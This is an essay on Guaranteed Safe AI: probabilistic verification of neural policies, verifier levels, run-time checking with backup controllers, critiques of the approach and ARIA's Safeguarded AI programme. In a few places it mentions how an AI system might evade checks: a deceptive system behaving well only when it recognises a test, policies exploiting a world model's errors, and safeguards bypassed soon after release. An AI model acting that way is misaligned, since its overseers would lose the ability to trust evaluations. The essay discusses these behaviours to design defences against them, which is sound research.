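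To verify a recurrent policy, one has to know which hidden states can actually occur. A box drawn around all of them also includes combinations that no real history produces, and the network may behave badly on these even though they never occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that measuring exactly how many of the possible hidden states lead to a bad action is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether any exist.

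Their method, RNN-ProVe, therefore estimates the number:

1. While the policy trains, record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment.
2. Train a classifier on these records to judge whether a given hidden state could occur in a given situation.
3. Pick a situation, generate hidden states at random, and keep the ones that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of these and count how often it chooses a bad action.

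The method needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee that its estimate is within ε of the true fraction with probability at least 1 − δ. The classifier needs a similar test on records it hasn't seen, and its error rate adds to the total margin of error.

The test cases were robots that navigate a grid and pairs of robots that push a box together. The baseline was an adapted version of an existing method that computes the fraction by bounding the network instead of sampling.

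| Task | Size of hidden state | Bounding method | RNN-ProVe | Margin, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43%, in 216 seconds | 1.42% | 1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | no answer in 45 minutes | 0.79% | 2.61 points |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
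| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

Once the classifier was built, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds each time. It needs the classifier because most random hidden states correspond to no real history. Without the classifier, the estimate for the smallest grid was 23.87% instead of 1.42%.

The bounding method failed at a hidden state of 12 numbers, which is discouraging for exact proofs about policies with memory. The certificates from RNN-ProVe are statistical, so they are not the sound bounds that davidad asks for. On the 16 by 16 grid, the margin is larger than the estimate, and the true fraction could be as high as 3.4%. Rare failures are much harder to bound. A margin of one in a million at 99% confidence would require about 2.6 trillion samples, and even then the classifier's error, 0.03% at best on the smallest grid, would be hundreds of times larger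 than the margin. The guarantee also assumes that training produced a representative range of histories.

Supporters could avoid recurrent networks altogether. In the plan as Kolly and Segerie describe it, separate modules estimate the state of the world from the sensor readings of the narrow, task-specific agents, and the agents act on that estimate. Such an agent might need little memory of its own. Kolly and Segerie concede that the separation might reduce performance, and the proof would also have to cover the estimator. Marzari and colleagues list Transformers, the architecture behind language models, as an open problem, because attention lacks the straight-line structure that many verifiers exploit and because the history it reads can vary in length.

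### The robot factory

A reviewer commenting under Kolly and Segerie's post found it implausible that anyone could use this approach to build and run a provably safe factory that makes robots. The reviewer called this "a minimal thing you'd need to be able to do with AIs" for them to be useful.

The doubt about scaling is understandable, because the neural certificates described earlier become difficult at four variables and a factory can have more than a thousand. An industrial robot arm commonly has six joints, so a hundred arms have 600 joint angles and 600 joint speeds, not counting the parts on the conveyor or the people on the floor.

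One reply is that the safety requirement can be much simpler than the machine. In Davidad's example, a person can be sure that a concert won't damage their ears if the sound stays below 80 decibels, without understanding anything about music. Similarly, a proof that the arms lose power whenever someone opens the gate might involve only a handful of variables. This is a sensible way to protect the workers, but it doesn't cover what the factory produces. The reviewer also asked how the plan would deal with software and physical objects that AI systems design and people then use. A fence can't contain those, so a proof about them needs a model of the world outside.

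The reviewer wanted davidad's side to build minimal prototypes aimed at the main points of disagreement. The reviewer expected them to fail and thought it better to learn this early, but said many people would be very surprised if they worked.

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie were unsure that model checking would scale beyond simple environments in time. They called the plan "impossible right now" and hoped for help from future AI systems that would be almost general but not yet too dangerous. About two years later, the co-author who reviewed the roadmap still thought no other plan could achieve what this one aimed to, but judged that it was "probably not going to happen in time".

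## The case for weaker guarantees, and what ARIA's programme did

A third position accepts much of the doubt about scaling but keeps most of the plan. Developers would still write a world model and a specification, but they would settle for less than a proof about everything the policy might do. They could accept a limit that holds only with high confidence, or check each action as the policy proposes it. Davidad has moved some way towards this view. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines Guaranteed Safe AI as any approach in which a verifier uses a world model and a specification to produce a quantitative guarantee. The paper allows guarantees of several strengths and ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10.

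| Level | What the verifier does | What developers get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing quantitative | no measured assurance |
| 1 to 3 | runs tests, at first ad hoc, then standardised, then randomly varied | a list of failures found |
| 4 and 5 | adapts its tests to the system's responses and, at level 5, to its internal states | a more thorough list |
| 6 and 7 | samples in a way that would eventually cover every input, at level 7 starting where trouble is likeliest | an estimate that becomes correct in the limit |
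| 8 | does the same, with a formula for how much it has not yet covered | an estimate with a known error |
| 9 | computes a sound bound | a limit that the true probability cannot exceed |
| 10 | does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | a limit that people can check themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. The original hypothesis was about level 9. Level 10 adds little for anyone who trusts the checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code.

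Levels 1 to 5 can reveal failures but put no limit on undiscovered ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

### What each kind of bound promises

The corridor robot shows how the higher levels differ. Under the fast policy, solving the equation by repetition gave a worst case of 4.8% after three rounds, but the true figure was 9.1%. This method has only an *asymptotic* guarantee, which means its estimates approach the right answer with more rounds, but a developer who stops early doesn't know how far off the latest one is.

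A formula for the remaining error fixes this. After k steps the robot is still in the corridor with probability 0.78^k, and at worst it would crash in all of those cases. The true figure must therefore lie between 4.8% and 52% after three rounds, and between 9.0% and 9.7% after 20. The upper figure is a sound bound. If a model is too large for this calculation, developers can sample runs at random instead, but the resulting bound holds only with a stated confidence.

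Suppose they simulate N independent runs and none fails. If the true failure probability were p, the chance of N clean runs would be (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN is about 3, so 3/N is an upper limit on p at 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million needs about 3 million clean runs. At one second per run, that takes 35 days on one computer, or 50 minutes on a thousand. (The 2.6 trillion samples mentioned earlier came from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to work for any failure rate. A clean record allows far fewer.)

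Sampling is attractive mainly because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the world model. A policy with memory or billions of parameters needs no special treatment as long as developers can run it.

Sampling has three weaknesses that a sound bound avoids. One is that a bad policy can pass by luck. A policy that fails on average twice in a million runs has a 0.25% chance of completing 3 million without a failure, so a laboratory that tried a thousand such policies should expect two or three to pass. A dishonest searcher could also keep changing the random numbers until a bad policy passed. To guard against this, Dalrymple (2024) suggests in *Safeguarded AI*, his programme thesis for ARIA, that the certificate be a full record of the randomised calculation and that the checker confirm that the random numbers came from a public source that nobody could manipulate.

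The credal set is a harder problem, because a simulator has to draw from one particular distribution. If developers simulate the fast robot with a crash probability of 0.01 per step, they will measure 4.8% however many runs they do, not the worst case of 9.1%. To measure the worst case, they must first find the worst distribution in the set. In the corridor it is easy to find, at the top of the interval, but in a large model the search is difficult, and if it misses the worst distribution, the limit is too low.

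The third weakness is that an attacker who knows the secret input doesn't choose inputs at random. The network with that input would easily pass 3 million random runs, and the measured limit would be correct for random inputs, but not for the attacker's. A sound bound over a credal set that includes the attacker's options would have to account for the secret input.

### Checking each action instead of the whole policy

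*Run-time verification* checks safety when the system acts instead of before deployment. Dalrymple's thesis recommends it for cases where checking every situation in advance would take exponential computation. The system needs a simpler *backup policy* with stronger guarantees, which takes over whenever the check fails. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes one design, the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to establish, over the next couple of steps, that the backup could still rescue the system, not that the main policy is safe.

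Consider a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres away. The backup policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. Every half second a neural network proposes an action, and the checker works out whether the backup could still stop in time afterwards. Here the network proposes holding the same speed each time:

| Distance left | Distance left after the proposed action | Needed to stop | Decision |
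|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 32.5 m | 22.5 m | allow |
| 32.5 m | 25 m | 22.5 m | allow |
| 25 m | 17.5 m | 22.5 m | refuse and brake |

The car stops 2.5 metres short of the obstacle. The checker doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the network can be any size, and developers can replace it without a new proof. This avoids the closed-loop calculations that the tools described earlier could not handle. The method is a form of shielding in which the checker permits an action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, so nobody has to list the permitted actions in advance.

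The guarantee still depends on the world model. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 28.1 metres to stop. It has only 25, so it hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second. The guarantee also requires an accurate distance sensor, a check that finishes within half a second, and a backup policy that has been verified in every state from which it might have to take over.

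The system also needs a safe state to retreat to. A car can stop at the roadside, although Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply disabling its controller in traffic would be dangerous. A message that someone has already read, or a design that a factory has already built, has no comparable safe state. The checker has to predict the consequences of such outputs before release, which brings back the full difficulty of modelling the world.

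Run-time verification also changes what supporters have to defend. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agreed, and replied that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't aim at guarantees about large models themselves. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, commented under her reply that methods for bounding the behaviour of simple networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He would use a gatekeeper that lets an AI's output reach the world only if it comes with a valid proof. Two prominent supporters were therefore no longer defending proofs about large policies, although proofs about smaller, specially trained policies remained possible.

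### What a bound is worth if the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, the minimum chance that the model is right at every step.

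| Chance of model error per step (ε) | Guarantee after 1,000 steps | Guarantee after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 90% |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and 100,000 in under three hours. The formula gives only a lower limit, since many errors in a model do no harm. But the limit falls quickly as the steps add up, which is a reason to deploy systems for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could shut down or enter a safe mode at the end of each period unless the verifier approves it again.

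The formula also gives the best argument for accepting less than a proof. If ε is one in a million and there are 1,000 steps, errors in the model could account for a failure probability of 0.1%. If sampling has bounded the policy's own failure probability at one in a million, the total is 0.1001%. A perfect proof would only reduce that to 0.1%, so an engineer with a limited budget would do better to improve the world model.

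The argument is weaker where an attacker or a capable policy might seek out rare failures. It also assumes that someone knows ε. To show from experience that ε is below one in a million, developers would need about 3 million steps without a model error, under conditions like those the system will meet later. Powerful AI is likely to change those conditions, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Training a policy inside the model can favour behaviour that exploits the model's mistakes, so an error rate measured under an old controller may underestimate the rate under a new one.

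Run-time monitoring offers some protection, because the system can switch to its backup if observations start to differ from the model's predictions. This works for a gradual change, such as brakes wearing out, but not for an error whose first sign is an accident.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the gap between model and world keeps the approach from working against the threats that matter most. His example was the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have ruined the mission. He thought engineers might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. He also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner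 than with models and specifications, which he considered the hardest parts.

Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that uses only that limit is valid for every temperature below 50. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. It also reduces the need for complete data about the starting conditions, which was another of Dickson's objections.

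She applied this to viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposed checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. As in the wet corridor, this caution has a drawback, because the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which enter cells in the same way. Even this reduced task requires far more biology than anyone has yet formalised. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals to verify biological designs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

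Ammann's account of what supporters promise is more accurate than Dickson's. He described them as seeking failure rates of 0%, but the 2024 paper explicitly allows probabilistic bounds. Ammann also has a good answer to the objection about short periods, because the simplex design needs to look only a few steps ahead. But she concedes a great deal about scope. She considers the approach best suited to non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and unpromising for chatbots.

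Hatfield-Dodds objected to this in a comment under her reply. He complained that supporters consider only closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of general AI when they discuss importance. He called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. He also thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That last point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only within the model, and the monitor tests whether the model still fits the world. His request for a demonstration was fair, and another commenter answered that ARIA was already funding projects that should serve as tests.

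### What ARIA set out to do

Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme, began with Dalrymple's thesis of February 2024. Its machine-learning area aimed to train a controller in simulation for a complex and important system, with verifiable limits on the controller's probability of failure. The controller had to beat those without such limits on both performance and resilience. Complexity theory leaves open whether a policy can be verifiable and also perform well, and success would have been direct evidence that it can.

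The thesis first asked for sound bounds. After consulting experts, Dalrymple published a revision that accepted levels 7 to 9. An estimate that is correct only in the limit could then qualify if the method also searched for worst cases. Level 7 is below what he and his co-authors say strong guarantees need. The revision made the goal easier to reach, but success at level 7 would have been weaker evidence for the original hypothesis.

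A separate applications area was meant to find users. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams across the UK would work on quantitative safety guarantees, and that Oxford would lead two of the projects. For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. It offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

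### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in November 2025, before choosing a winner. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. The £18 million was meant to develop abilities, many of which he now expected to "come online soon by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

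This reasoning is stronger for some parts of the cancelled work than for others. The thesis set four objectives for the area: helping people write world models, reasoning coherently about them, establishing safety guarantees, and training policies that could be certified. General progress in coding and mathematics plausibly helps with the first three. Training a policy to be verifiable is more specialised, and frontier developers have less commercial reason to pursue it, but the hypothesis depends most on this part. The cancellation therefore left the central experiment undone and is little evidence of how it would have turned out.

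ARIA then turned the applications area towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. The original hope was that a successful programme would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress, which it says disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

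In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. Her view counts against the last clause of davidad's hypothesis, which requires a coalition to adopt the plan in time.

Neural controllers remain in scope. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be unattainable, and proposes neural certificates instead. For automated systems, she describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. This is close to the third position, because the guarantee covers the combined system and the main controller needn't be safe on its own.

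The first applications are in computer security. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The systems include some that contain AI agents, and code that runs on Android phones. Such proofs are a more realistic target because much of what they describe is software, and attackers create an immediate need for them. Hatfield-Dodds said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he was broadly in favour of using AI to build verified software, but that it was no substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann's answer is that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. That is a reasonable aim, but achieving it wouldn't show that anyone can verify a learned policy.

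Some of the earlier application projects continued. ARIA highlights SAILS, which studies medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. It is now developing tools with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork for a world model, but the project hasn't yet produced a controller with a proven bound.

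The programme runs until the end of 2027. In December 2026, ARIA's programme page still described its demonstration in a critical domain as a future step. The possible subjects included secure software, grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials.
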